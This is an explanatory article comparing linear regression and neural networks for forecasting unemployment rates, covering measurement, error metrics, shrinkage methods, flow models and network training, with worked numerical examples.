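# Linear regression and neural networks for forecasting national unemployment rates: accuracy, data requirements and interpretability

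## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labour force that is without work and looking for it. Central banks, finance ministries and private economists forecast it from one month to several years ahead. Many use linear regression, which predicts the rate from a weighted sum of other numbers, such as last month's rate and the latest figure for industrial production. Since the 1990s some have tried neural networks instead. A neural network also starts from weighted sums, but passes them through nonlinear functions, so the effect of one input can depend on the size of another. This might help the network capture the sudden jump in unemployment at the start of a recession. It also makes the network more prone to fitting noise, especially since national unemployment series are short.

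### How statisticians measure the rate

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* defines people in the United States as unemployed if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could start now. Workers waiting to be recalled from a temporary layoff also count, even if they aren't looking for work. Someone who only reads job advertisements does not count, and neither does a student who applies in April for work that can't begin until June. Both are outside the labour force, which consists of the employed and the unemployed.

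The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Labour Force, Australia* (2026) reported 732,000 unemployed and 14,782,700 employed people in September 2026. The unemployment rate was therefore 732,000 divided by a labour force of 15,514,700, or 4.7%. Employment fell by 39,300 that month, but unemployment rose by only 8,900 because the labour force shrank by about 30,000. People without jobs who stop looking for work are not counted in the labour force, so forecasting the unemployment rate requires forecasting how many people will look for work as well as how many will have jobs.

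Both countries rely on a monthly survey. American interviewers contact about 60,000 households, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a 90% chance that the resulting estimate of unemployment is within about 300,000 people of what a full census would find. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, that is just under 0.2 of a percentage point. So a forecast could match the true rate and still miss the published one by 0.1 of a point.

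The US publishes each month's unemployment rate early in the next month, and Australia publishes its rate on the third Thursday. The Australian survey for October 2025 covered 28 September to 11 October, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Unemployment rate falls to 4.3%* (2025), so the figure published in mid-November described conditions about five weeks earlier. The bureau publishes both a seasonally adjusted rate, which removes the regular calendar pattern, and a smoother trend rate. In September 2026 they were 4.7% and 4.6%. At short horizons, a gap of 0.1 percentage points can be as large as the forecast errors, so a forecaster has to specify which rate is the target.

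### Why the rate is hard to forecast

In most months the unemployment rate changes by 0.2 percentage points or less, and high unemployment in one month nearly always continues into the next. Economists call this persistence. It makes a decent forecast very easy to produce but hard to improve on, because last month's figure already contains most of what can be known about this month's.

Unemployment rises faster than it falls, because firms can lay off thousands of people in a week while jobseekers find posts one at a time. US unemployment went from 5% at the end of 2007 to 10% in October 2009, then took six years to get back to 5%. A simple linear regression on past unemployment uses the same weights whether unemployment is rising or falling, so this asymmetry is one of the main reasons to try a nonlinear model.

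The fast rises are also rare. Australia's monthly series has 585 observations from February 1978 to October 2026 but covers only three recessions. The American monthly series starts in 1948 and covers twelve. The effective sample size for learning how unemployment behaves at the start of a downturn is therefore three or twelve, and the hundreds of calm months add little.

*Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a book-length review of the field, describes unemployment data as persistent within a regime but prone to sudden changes from one regime to the next. The extreme case is April 2020, when the US rate jumped from 4.4% to 14.8% in one month. Some breaks come from changes in measurement rather than in the economy. The United States redesigned its survey in 1994, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics warned in 2026 that new questions and a new rotation of households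 might shift some of its detailed series.

Unemployment lags the rest of the economy, which helps forecasters because they can use series that move earlier as predictors, or inputs to a forecast. Petropoulos and colleagues single out a measure that David Hendry proposed in 2001, which is the long-term interest rate minus inflation and minus output growth. When borrowing costs after inflation exceed output growth, hiring is less profitable and unemployment tends to rise.

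The same review found no single best model as of 2020, because the ranking varied with the country, the period and the forecast horizon. Studies from 1998 and 1999 gave some evidence that nonlinear models did better within a contraction or an expansion and worse across business cycles, while a 2003 study favoured highly persistent linear models.

### A forecast in use

On 3 November 2026 the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a point to 4.85%. Its *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board* (2026) projected that unemployment would rise by more than the bank had expected in August. *RBA believes unemployment needs to go higher* (2026), from the Australian economics site MacroBusiness, reports a forecast of 5.1% by the end of 2028, up from 4.8% in August. The bank raised rates despite a weakening labour market because inflation was still too high, and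 how much weakening to expect was central to the debate over the increase. Three of the nine board members opposed the increase and warned that a much sharper downturn might be close, according to MacroBusiness' *RBA to remain on hold as recession risks build* (2026).

An official projection like this combines models with staff judgement. The Reserve Bank of Australia's August *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2026) explains that staff choose among models and depart from them when recent data or conversations with firms suggest a different outcome. They also assume that interest rates will follow a path taken from financial markets. In August they judged that weak labour data in the June quarter mostly reflected a temporary pause in hiring, and they forecast that the unemployment rate would rise slowly from 4.4% in June 2026 to 4.8% at the end of 2028.

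The rate passed 4.8% within three months and reached 4.9% in October, a five-year high, according to The Straits Times' *Australia's jobless rate hits five-year high* (2026). The long-range forecast could still prove right, since the rate could fall back by 2028. The bank had also put a 90% range of 3% to 6½% around its end-2028 figure, based on the size of its past errors. A government would need to plan for very different spending on benefits at the two ends of that range.

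### Level, change and horizon

The horizon is the length of time between making a forecast and the date it is for. Suppose the latest rate is 4.7% and the horizon is 12 months. A forecaster can predict either the level a year from now, say 5.0%, or the change, +0.3 percentage points. Adding the predicted change to the latest rate gives the predicted level, so if the outcome is 5.2%, the error is 0.2 points either way. When a model is fitted to the level, most of the fit comes from carrying the latest rate forward. Fitting it to the change removes that part and leaves only the movement to predict.

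The simplest forecast is that the rate will not change. This no-change forecast needs no model and no data beyond the last published figure, so it is the minimum standard for other forecasts. Professional forecasters sometimes predict no change too. On the morning of 19 November 2026, hours before the October figure came out, The Queenslander's *Jobs numbers to be scrutinised ahead of final rate call* (2026) reported that economists expected the rate to hold at 4.7%. The published rate was 4.9%, so the error was 0.2 percentage points. October had ended nearly three weeks earlier, so a "one-month-ahead" forecast, counted from the last published figure, can be an estimate for a month that has already ended.

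Unemployment moves much more over a year, which gives a good model more room to beat the no-change forecast, as the size of two errors for October 2026 shows. The rate in October 2025 was 4.3%, and a no-change forecast made from that figure missed by 0.6 percentage points. In November 2025 the RBA forecast that unemployment would stay at 4.4% to the end of 2027, as MacroBusiness' *Australia's labour market is weaker than it looks* (2025) reported, and that missed by 0.5 points. The comparison is rough because the bank forecasts quarters and October is one month, and a lead of 0.1 points on a single outcome is no evidence of skill in any case.

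### Why a high R-squared proves little

Many papers report R-squared, the share of the variation in a series that a model accounts for. It is one minus the sum of squared forecast errors, divided by the sum of squared deviations of the outcomes from their average:

R² = 1 − Σ(outcome − forecast)² / Σ(outcome − average outcome)²

Some scores divide a forecast's error by the error of always predicting the long-run average. Unemployment moves far from its average over several decades, so almost any forecast that starts from last month's figure will look very accurate by comparison.

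If a series has a stable average and spread, the no-change forecast of its level has an R-squared of 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the current rate and the rate at the chosen horizon. For example, if the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.99, the one-month forecast has an R-squared of 0.98. The same forecast predicts a change of zero every month, so its R-squared is about zero when it is scored on the change in the rate, even though its errors are the same.

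Charts mislead in the same way. On a chart covering forty years, the lines for one-month forecasts and outcomes seem to coincide. A closer view of a recession often shows that the forecast line is the actual line shifted one month to the right.

Persistence can also make unrelated series look related. Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed in 1974 that regressing one persistent series on another, unrelated one often yields a high R-squared. An R-squared of 0.98 for an unemployment model is therefore hard to interpret without the no-change forecast's score on the same months.

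### Two ways to average the errors

It is more useful to look at the errors themselves, in percentage points. Mean absolute error (MAE) is their average size, ignoring sign. Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large errors extra weight. Here are two invented forecasters over the same four months, with each error equal to the outcome minus the forecast:

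| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Forecaster B | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A's absolute errors add up to 1.2 over the four months, so its MAE is 0.30. Its squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.175, so its RMSE is 0.42. A has the lower MAE and B has the lower RMSE. Nearly all of A's squared error comes from month 4, which in a real series would probably be the start of a recession. Which forecaster is better depends on how much worse one big miss is than several small ones for whoever has to act on the forecast.

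The choice of error measure even changes which forecast is best. If there is an 85% chance that unemployment will be 4.5% next year and a 15% chance that a recession will raise it to 6.5%, the median, 4.5%, minimizes expected absolute error, while the mean, 4.8%, minimizes expected squared error, although neither outcome is 4.8%. This difference arises in practice because unemployment has a long upper tail.

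Dividing a model's MAE by the no-change forecast's MAE puts results on a common scale. A ratio below 1 means the model had a smaller average error than the no-change forecast. In the Australian example above, the RBA's ratio was 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83, based on one observation.

### Training data, test data and overfitting

A score is a meaningful measure of forecast accuracy only if it is calculated on data that was not used to build the model. Forecasters therefore split past observations by date. They use the earlier ones, called the training data, to set the model's weights, and the later ones, called the test data, only for scoring. In the usual version, a pseudo out-of-sample test, the forecaster moves through the historical data one month at a time and bases each forecast only on earlier observations.

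This care is needed because models can overfit. A model with enough adjustable weights can reproduce the training data almost perfectly, including its random noise, and its forecasts of new data then get worse. A flexible model trained on three recessions can fit the peculiarities of all three, but a fourth will have different ones. Petropoulos and colleagues note that simple methods are less prone to overfitting than complex ones, which is one reason simple methods remain hard to outperform.

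### FRED-MD and the Survey of Professional Forecasters

Many tests on American data take their predictors from FRED-MD, a public monthly database of more than 100 US economic series. Michael McCracken of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and Serena Ng of Columbia University built it so that researchers could work from the same data. Its series include output, employment, housing, prices, interest rates and the stock market, and go back to 1959, a span of some 800 months and nine recessions. The St. Louis bank keeps past editions, so researchers can use real-time data, meaning the figures as they stood on the day of the forecast. The unemployment rate changes little after publication, but agencies can heavily revise some of the series used to predict it.

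The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) provides a human benchmark. It has collected economists' forecasts every quarter since 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. The bank reported that, early in 2026, 37 forecasters expected US unemployment to be 4.5% in the fourth quarter of the year. Its *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) shows that the panel, by then 32 people, had lowered its projected path for the rate to between 4.2% and 4.3%.

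The SPF is harder to beat than the no-change forecast because its members can use any model they like and also read the news. The panel forecasts quarterly averages and normally replies mid-quarter, when the first month's unemployment rate is already public. This gives it one more month of data than a model that uses data only up to the end of the previous quarter.

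## Building a forecast with linear regression

To build a regression forecast, the forecaster first picks a target and a horizon, transforms each series, and decides how many past months to include and which other series to add. The forecaster then fits the weights and enters the latest figures. A computer does the fitting in a fraction of a second, so most of the skill is in the earlier choices.

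Forecasters doing policy work often predict the change in the unemployment rate over the next 12 months, because a change in interest rates can take a year or more to fully affect hiring.

### Transforming the series

Persistent series can look related when they aren't, so forecasters usually transform each one until its average is roughly stable. Unemployment is already a percentage, so they take its monthly change. Industrial production is an index that grows over the decades, so they take its percentage growth, usually measured as the change in its logarithm. They do the same for share prices.

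Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods for forecasting macroeconomic time series*, prepared 170 monthly US series in this way. They also dropped observations that were more than six times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the data) away from the median. This rule keeps a few unusual months from dominating the weights, but applied today it would also delete the April 2020 jump in unemployment.

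### Forecasting from past unemployment

The simplest regression uses only the history of the rate itself. Economists call it an autoregression (AR). Write u(t) for the unemployment rate in month t and Δu(t) for its change since the month before. An autoregression with p past values, or lags, is

Δu(t+1) = a + φ₁Δu(t) + φ₂Δu(t−1) + … + φₚΔu(t−p+1) + error

The forecaster estimates a and the φ's by ordinary least squares (OLS), choosing the values that minimize the sum of squared errors in the training data.

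An autoregression can also use the level of the rate. Here is an AR1, with one lag and invented coefficients:

u(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.98 × u(t)

If the rate is 5.0%, the forecast for the next month is also 5.0%. If the rate is 4.0%, the forecast is 4.02%, because each month closes 2% of the gap to 5.0%. A regression on levels therefore pulls every forecast towards a long-run average. A regression on changes has no such average to return to, so its forecasts continue the recent trend for a few months and then level off at whatever rate they have reached. The two methods give almost the same forecast one month ahead, but their forecasts can differ a lot two years ahead.

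The number of lags is a trade-off, since too few leave out useful history and too many add coefficients that mostly fit noise. Forecasters either fix the number, often at 4 or 12 for monthly data, or compute a score for each candidate and take the lowest:

score = T × ln(sum of squared errors / T) + penalty × number of coefficients

The Akaike criterion (AIC) sets the penalty at 2. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) sets it at ln T, where T is the number of months in the training data. For 600 months, ln T is about 6.4, so BIC tends to pick shorter models.

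### Direct and iterated forecasts

A monthly equation can be used to forecast next year's rate in two ways. An iterated forecast applies the one-month equation repeatedly, using each forecast as the input for the next. In the AR1 above, a rate of 4.0% becomes 4.02% after one month, 4.04% after two, and about 4.2% after twelve.

A direct forecast uses a separate regression for the chosen horizon:

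u(t+12) − u(t) = b + ρ₁Δu(t) + ρ₂Δu(t−1) + … + ρₚΔu(t−p+1) + error

To fit this equation, the forecaster needs past months for which the change in unemployment over the following year is already known. If the data end in October 2026, the last training example pairs the October 2025 figures with the change from then to October 2026. The forecaster then puts the October 2026 figures into the fitted equation to forecast unemployment in October 2027.

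Iterating compounds any error in the monthly equation. Suppose the true coefficient in the AR1 is 0.97, with the same long-run average of 5.0%. Starting from an unemployment rate of 4.0%, using the true coefficient raises the one-month forecast only from 4.02% to 4.03%, but it raises the 12-month forecast from 4.2% to 4.3%. A direct regression avoids this compounding because it fits the 12-month change, but OLS estimates its coefficients less precisely.

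Theory doesn't settle which problem is worse, so Marcellino and colleagues ran both methods on their 170 series, with forecasts from 1979 to 2002. With four lags, and excluding prices, wages and money, the mean squared error of the direct forecasts was on average 3% higher than that of the iterated ones at 12 months and 9% higher at 24 months. For prices, wages and money, the direct forecasts did better, by 13% at 12 months, but the advantage vanished once the iterated model had 12 lags. This suggests that the shorter monthly equation had too few lags for those series. In *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann used theory and simulations to reach a compatible conclusion, that iterated forecasts are more accurate in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may be more accurate if the monthly model is wrong.

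Iterating is a sensible default for an autoregression of unemployment, though the gain is small. If the equation includes other series, a forecaster who iterates must predict those too, usually with a vector autoregression (VAR). This is a set of regressions in which each series depends on past values of all of them. With 100 series and four lags, a VAR has 40,000 coefficients, excluding the constants. A direct regression needs one equation and no forecasts of the predictors, so it is the usual choice when there are many predictors.

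### Adding other predictors

A direct regression of the 12-month change on n predictors, x₁ to xₙ, looks like this:

u(t+12) − u(t) = b + β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + … + βₙxₙ(t) + error

Past changes in unemployment can be among the x's. Here is an example with two predictors and invented coefficients:

12-month change = 0.1 − 0.2 × (industrial production growth, %) − 0.02 × (share price change, %)

Suppose industrial production has fallen by 1% and share prices by 10%. The forecast change is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = +0.5 percentage points, so an unemployment rate of 4.0% becomes a forecast of 4.5%. The coefficient on share prices is a tenth the size of the one on industrial production, but share prices fell ten times as much, so each predictor contributes 0.2 points. The size of a coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the units.

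The standard errors that software prints next to the coefficients of such an equation usually make the estimates look more precise than they are. The ordinary formula assumes independent errors, but the change from January to January and the change from February to February have eleven months in common, so their errors are strongly correlated. This does not affect the forecasts themselves.

Choosing predictors is partly a matter of judgement. In a Bank of England working paper, *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, Buckmann and Joseph (2022) forecast the change in US unemployment a year ahead using the FRED-MD database. They also tried models with many predictors, but concluded that a small set chosen by experts gave the best trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

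### What to do with a hundred predictors

Experts choosing the predictors may leave out a useful one, but OLS works poorly with every FRED-MD series at once. Each extra coefficient adds estimation error, and once there are more coefficients than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. *Forecasting using a large number of predictors* (De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin, 2008) uses 131 series but a moving window of only ten years, or 120 monthly observations.

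One remedy is to penalise large coefficients. After rescaling every predictor to the same average and spread, so that units don't matter, the forecaster chooses the β's that minimise one of these:

Ridge: Σ(outcome − forecast)² + ν × Σβ²

Lasso: Σ(outcome − forecast)² + ν × Σ|β|

The constant ν sets the strength of the penalty. When ν is zero, both formulas reduce to OLS. As ν grows, the coefficients shrink towards zero and the forecast moves towards a constant. ν is a hyperparameter, a setting the forecaster chooses before fitting, ideally by trying several values on data held back from the fit.

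Squaring makes a big difference to small coefficients. The square of 0.01 is 0.0001, so ridge gains almost nothing by pushing a coefficient of 0.01 all the way to zero. The lasso penalty falls at the same rate however small the coefficient already is, so many coefficients end at exactly zero. When the predictors are uncorrelated and equally scaled, ridge multiplies every OLS coefficient by the same fraction, while lasso subtracts a fixed amount and stops at zero. With a fraction of 0.8 and an amount of 0.1, three invented coefficients change as follows:

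| | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Ridge | 0.40 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Lasso | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |

Another remedy is to compress the predictors before running the regression. A factor is a weighted average of all the series:

F₁(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t)

The usual method, principal components, picks the weights that give F₁ the largest possible variance, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. If most series fall together in a recession, F₁ will track that common fall. The second factor captures as much as possible of the remaining variation while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The forecaster keeps the first few, say r of them, and runs an ordinary regression:

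u(t+12) − u(t) = b + γ₁F₁(t) + … + γᵣFᵣ(t) + error

With three factors, OLS has to estimate four coefficients instead of 132.

Ridge and factors look like different ideas, but De Mol and colleagues show that they are closely related. Any ridge forecast can be rewritten as a regression on all the principal components, in which each component's contribution is multiplied by

d / (d + ν/T)

where d is the component's variance. Suppose ν/T is 2. A dominant component with a variance of 20 keeps 91% of its OLS contribution, and a minor one with a variance of 0.1 keeps 5%. A factor regression makes the same cut abruptly, with 100% for the first r components and nothing for the rest. Economic series move together, so a few components have most of the variance and the two methods give similar forecasts. Both would fail if unemployment depended on something that barely shows up in the other series,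 because both discard minor components. Lasso has the advantage there, since it selects predictors by how well they forecast the target.

De Mol and colleagues tested all three methods by forecasting American industrial production and consumer prices 12 months ahead, from 1970 to 2002. They did not forecast unemployment. With a suitable penalty, ridge and lasso forecasts were highly correlated with the factor forecasts and had similar errors. Lasso did so with 5 to 25 predictors. All three methods clearly beat a simple benchmark similar to a no-change forecast up to 1985, but most of that advantage had disappeared by the second half of the test period.

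Lasso's short list of predictors is not a reliable guide to what drives the economy, because it changed between the beginning and the end of the test and included odd choices such as regional housing series. The list is unstable because many predictors move together, which is also why factors work. If factory employment and factory hours rise and fall together, lasso can use either one, and a few new months of data can change which one it selects. The switch hardly changes the forecast, but it would change any explanation of rising unemployment based on the list.

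Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tested whether a short list of predictors fits the data best. They built a model that estimates both the share of useful predictors and the amount of shrinkage, and applied it to monthly US industrial production growth with 130 possible predictors. The best-fitting versions used about 30 of them, but no particular 30 stood out, and the model didn't consistently exclude any series. In simulations where all 100 predictors mattered a little, lasso set far too many coefficients to zero. They acknowledge that their method relies on an assumption about how the non-zero coefficients are distributed, and that it can mistake a short list for a long one when the few useful series closely resemble many useless ones. The results are still a good reason to prefer ridge or factors when the only aim is a forecast. Chi, Fan and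 colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, found that shrinkage was essential for forecasting US unemployment one month ahead.

### Regressions from economic theory

Economic theory offers a different way to keep an equation short. Arthur Okun, an American economist, described in 1962 how unemployment tends to fall when output grows quickly and rise when it grows slowly. Okun's law, as a regression, is

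change in unemployment = −c × (output growth − g)

where g is the growth rate that keeps unemployment steady. If c is 0.5 and g is 2%, to take invented values, a year without growth adds one percentage point to the unemployment rate.

Ball, Leigh and Loungani (2013), in *Okun's Law*, found the relationship strong and stable in most of 20 advanced economies, including during the recession of 2008–09. The coefficient differed widely between countries, so a forecaster can't use another country's estimate. A bigger difficulty is that the equation needs a forecast of output growth. In the example above, half of any error in that forecast would carry over into the unemployment forecast. The law also offers little advantage over professional forecasters, who already seem to use it. Ball, Jalles and Loungani (2015), in *Do forecasters believe in Okun's Law?*, found that professional forecasts of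 growth and unemployment are related by a coefficient close to the one in the actual data.

The growth rate g can also drift. If the economy's potential growth slows, unemployment can hold steady at a lower rate of growth, and an equation with a fixed g will keep predicting rises that don't happen. *Okun's Law and Potential Output* (2015), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, compared a fixed OLS equation with one that revises its estimate of potential growth after each error. The revising version recovered after a break of this kind, but the OLS forecasts and those of the bank's own staff did not adjust in the same way.

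The Phillips curve links unemployment to wage growth or inflation. In its modern form, inflation runs above what people expected when unemployment is below some sustainable rate, u*:

inflation − expected inflation = −k × (u − u*)

Economists mostly use the Phillips curve to forecast inflation. Solving it for unemployment gives u = u* − (inflation surprise)/k, where u* is the natural rate of unemployment and k measures how strongly inflation responds to unemployment. This equation has two weaknesses as a forecast of unemployment. Nobody observes u*, and a small k magnifies any error in the inflation surprise. An inflation surprise of half a percentage point implies unemployment one point below u* if k is 0.5, but five points below if k is 0.1.

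Theory can also supply a single predictor for a statistical model. One example is Hendry's measure, which compares borrowing costs with output growth. Petropoulos and colleagues report that Hendry used it in a regression where unemployment tends to return to the level the measure implies, with extra terms to absorb outliers and sudden shifts. They report that its forecasts did well over the business cycle compared with those of purely statistical models.

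### Forecasting from flows

All of these equations model unemployment as a single number. In *The Ins and Outs of Forecasting Unemployment*, Barnichon and Nekarda (2012) instead forecast the flows of people into and out of unemployment. They compare unemployment to the water in a bathtub, where you can tell where the level is heading from how fast water is running in and draining out.

Let s be the monthly rate at which employed people become unemployed, and f the rate at which unemployed people leave unemployment. If both stayed constant, the unemployment rate would settle at

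u* = s / (s + f)

(This u* comes from current flows and has nothing to do with the sustainable rate in the Phillips curve.) Each month the actual rate closes a share of the gap:

u(t+1) = u(t) + (1 − e^−(s+f)) × (u* − u(t))

Suppose s is 0.03 and f is 0.57, so that unemployment is steady at 5.0%. Layoffs then raise s to 0.04. The new u* is 0.04/0.61, or 6.6%, and unemployment closes 46% of the remaining gap each month, reaching 5.7% after one month and 6.1% after two. A regression on past unemployment would still predict a rate near 5% when the layoffs began. In American data from 1951 to 2011, unemployment closed 90% of the gap in about four months on average, so current flows help forecast it for roughly that long.

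To look further ahead, Barnichon and Nekarda forecast s and f with a small VAR that also includes new claims for unemployment benefits and an index of job advertisements. The VAR is linear, but the formula that converts the flows into an unemployment rate is nonlinear. They re-estimated the VAR for each forecast on the latest 15 years of data, which worked better than using 10 years, 20 years or the whole history.

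These are the root mean squared errors, in percentage points, of 89 forecasts between 1976 and 2006. The Greenbook is the Federal Reserve staff's forecast.

| | Current quarter | Next quarter | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow model | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Greenbook | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| SPF | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

Only the gains for the current quarter were statistically significant. Part of them may come from using later versions of the benefit claims and job advertisement data than forecasters had at the time. Without those two series, the improvement over the Greenbook was just under 20% for the current quarter and about zero for the next. However, the flow model was more accurate at every horizon than a linear VAR that used the same data, which suggests that the nonlinear formula itself helps. For the current quarter, the flow model's error over 1976–2011 was 0.15,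 compared with 0.19 for the VAR.

The model did less well from 2007 to 2012. Its error was 0.16 for the current quarter, against 0.17 for the SPF, and 1.94 for a year ahead, against 1.58 for the SPF. Unusually many people left the labour force in those years, and the model includes only employment and unemployment. A version that also included people outside the labour force cut the current-quarter error to 0.13 but was even less accurate a year ahead.

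Where people move between jobs more slowly, unemployment takes longer to approach u*, so today's flows should help forecast unemployment further ahead. Barnichon and Garda (2016), in *Forecasting unemployment across countries*, tested the method in several OECD countries and found substantial gains over professional forecasts, with especially large gains a year ahead for European countries.

### What a straight line cannot represent

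In the two-predictor example, falls of 1% in production and 10% in share prices raise the forecast by 0.4 points compared with no change in either, and rises of the same size lower it by 0.4 points. Doubling the falls doubles the effect. A given fall in share prices adds the same amount whether production is rising or falling. A linear regression imposes these patterns whatever the data. None of them fits recessions well, because unemployment rises faster than it falls, and falling demand and tight credit can make each other worse.

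A linear regression can capture nonlinear effects if the forecaster specifies them. Adding the square of production growth lets large falls have a disproportionately greater effect than small ones. Adding the product of production growth and the share price change lets the effect of each depend on the other. A threshold regression uses one set of weights when unemployment is rising and another when it is falling. OLS can estimate all of these models, but only after the forecaster has chosen the terms and the threshold. The right terms are hard to identify because 100 predictors form 4,950 possible pairs, and there are only twelve American recessions from which to judge which pairs matter.

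## Building a forecast with a neural network

A neural network is also a regression on nonlinear terms, but the forecaster fits the terms to the data instead of specifying them in advance. The forecaster chooses the target, horizon, predictors and transformations as for a linear regression. The extra work is choosing the network's size and shape and preventing overfitting.

### One hidden layer

The simplest network has a single hidden layer, a set of intermediate quantities known as hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the predictors, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed function a, the activation function. For n predictors and m hidden units:

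hⱼ = a(bⱼ + wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₙxₙ), for j = 1, …, m

forecast = c + γ₁h₁ + γ₂h₂ + … + γₘhₘ

The forecaster chooses m and a, and training sets everything else. Two popular activation functions are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

If the activation function is a straight line, a(z) = z, the hidden layer adds nothing. With one predictor and two hidden units, the network becomes

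forecast = c + γ₁(b₁ + w₁x) + γ₂(b₂ + w₂x) = (c + γ₁b₁ + γ₂b₂) + (γ₁w₁ + γ₂w₂)x

The two brackets on the right are an intercept and a slope, so this is a linear regression. Adding predictors, units or layers doesn't change that, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

Chi and colleagues tested how much nonlinearity matters in their network. Its activation function, the leaky ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 1 makes the whole network linear. When they used that slope and kept all other settings fixed, the forecasts of US unemployment one month ahead were nearly identical to those of the nonlinear network.

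A hidden unit, like a factor, starts from a weighted average of many series. A factor's weights capture as much of the variation in the predictors as possible, while training sets the hidden unit's weights to reduce the forecast error.

### Counting the weights

With 10 predictors and 8 hidden units, the hidden layer has 80 weights and 8 constants, and the output has 8 weights and 1 constant. That makes 97 numbers to estimate, against 11 for a linear regression with an intercept. A second hidden layer uses the first layer's outputs as its inputs and adds more:

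| Model with 10 predictors | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 11 |
| One hidden layer of 8 units | 97 |
| Two hidden layers of 8 units | 169 |
| Three hidden layers of 25 units | 1,601 |

The network in the last row is the largest that Buckmann and Joseph considered in their Bank of England paper. It has more than two weights for each of the about 700 months in their data.

The number of weights in a network is only a rough guide to the risk of overfitting. Goulet Coulombe (2022), in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, forecast US inflation with a network of more than two million weights and fewer than 250 quarters of data. The paper appeals to double descent, in which a network's error on new data first falls as the network grows, then rises until the network is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and can then fall again as it grows further.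 How the forecaster trains a network can therefore matter as much as its size.

### The two-predictor example as a network

The earlier regression example forecast the 12-month change in unemployment from industrial production growth and the share price change. Here is a small ReLU network with the same inputs, in per cent, and invented weights:

h₁ = max(0, −production − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, −shares/10 − 0.5)

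12-month change = 0.6 × h₁ + 0.4 × h₂

If production falls by 1% and share prices by 10%, both hidden units equal 0.5 and the forecast is 0.3 + 0.2 = +0.5 percentage points, the same as the regression's. For other inputs the two models disagree:

| Production and share prices | h₁ | h₂ | Network | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall by 1% and 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Fall by 3% and 30% | 2.5 | 2.5 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
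| Rise by 1% and 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

Tripling the falls multiplies the network's forecast by five, because the first 0.5% of a fall in production and the first 5% of a fall in share prices have no effect. Rises have no effect either. The network can therefore forecast the sharp increases in unemployment of a recession without also forecasting sharp decreases in good years. But it can never forecast a fall in unemployment. Adding a third unit, max(0, production), with a weight of −0.1 would fix this by lowering the forecast by 0.1 points for each 1% rise in production.

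Each unit in this example uses only one predictor, so the effect of a fall in production still doesn't depend on share prices. A unit that uses both predictors, such as max(0, −production − shares/10 − 1), can make it depend on them. This unit equals zero if production falls by 1% and share prices hold steady, or if share prices fall by 10% and production holds steady. If both falls happen together, it equals 1.

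Whether +2.5 is a better forecast than +1.3 depends on what unemployment did after large falls in the past, and there have been few of them. If the true relationship is a straight line, the network's extra 1.2 points are error.

Buckmann and Joseph found a bend like this in real data. In their network, a large fall in share prices sharply raised the forecast of unemployment a year ahead, while a large rise lowered it only slightly. Ridge regression, which can only fit a straight line, gave a steep slope in both directions. Three other machine-learning methods produced much the same bend, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one method, although all four were trained on data from the same recessions.

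With enough hidden units and data, a network can approximate any continuous relationship, but only within the range of the training data. Beyond that range, a ReLU network's forecasts continue in a straight line and a tanh network's flatten out. Two networks can therefore produce the same forecasts for every past month but very different ones for a fall in production deeper than any on record.

### Training by gradient descent

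OLS has a formula for its coefficients. A network has none, so the computer starts from small random weights and improves them in many small steps. At each step it makes forecasts for past months, measures their squared error and works out how much that error would change if each weight rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. The computer then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

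new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose the example network forecasts +2.5 after falls of 3% and 30%, but unemployment rises by only 2.0 points. The gradient for the weight on h₁ is

2 × (forecast − outcome) × h₁ = 2 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.5

With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight drops from 0.6 to 0.575, and the weight on h₂ drops from 0.4 to 0.375. The forecast for these inputs is now 2.4, so this update has removed about a quarter of the error. A full step would also adjust the weights inside the hidden units. The computer finds their gradients by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output, a procedure known as backpropagation.

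In a month when production rises, h₁ and its gradient are both zero, so that month doesn't affect the unit's weights. Only months in which production fell by more than 0.5% affect them. A network trained on 700 months can therefore learn its response to a slump from only the few months that contain one. If a unit is zero in every month, gradient descent can't change its weights. The leaky ReLU avoids this problem because its slope is never zero.

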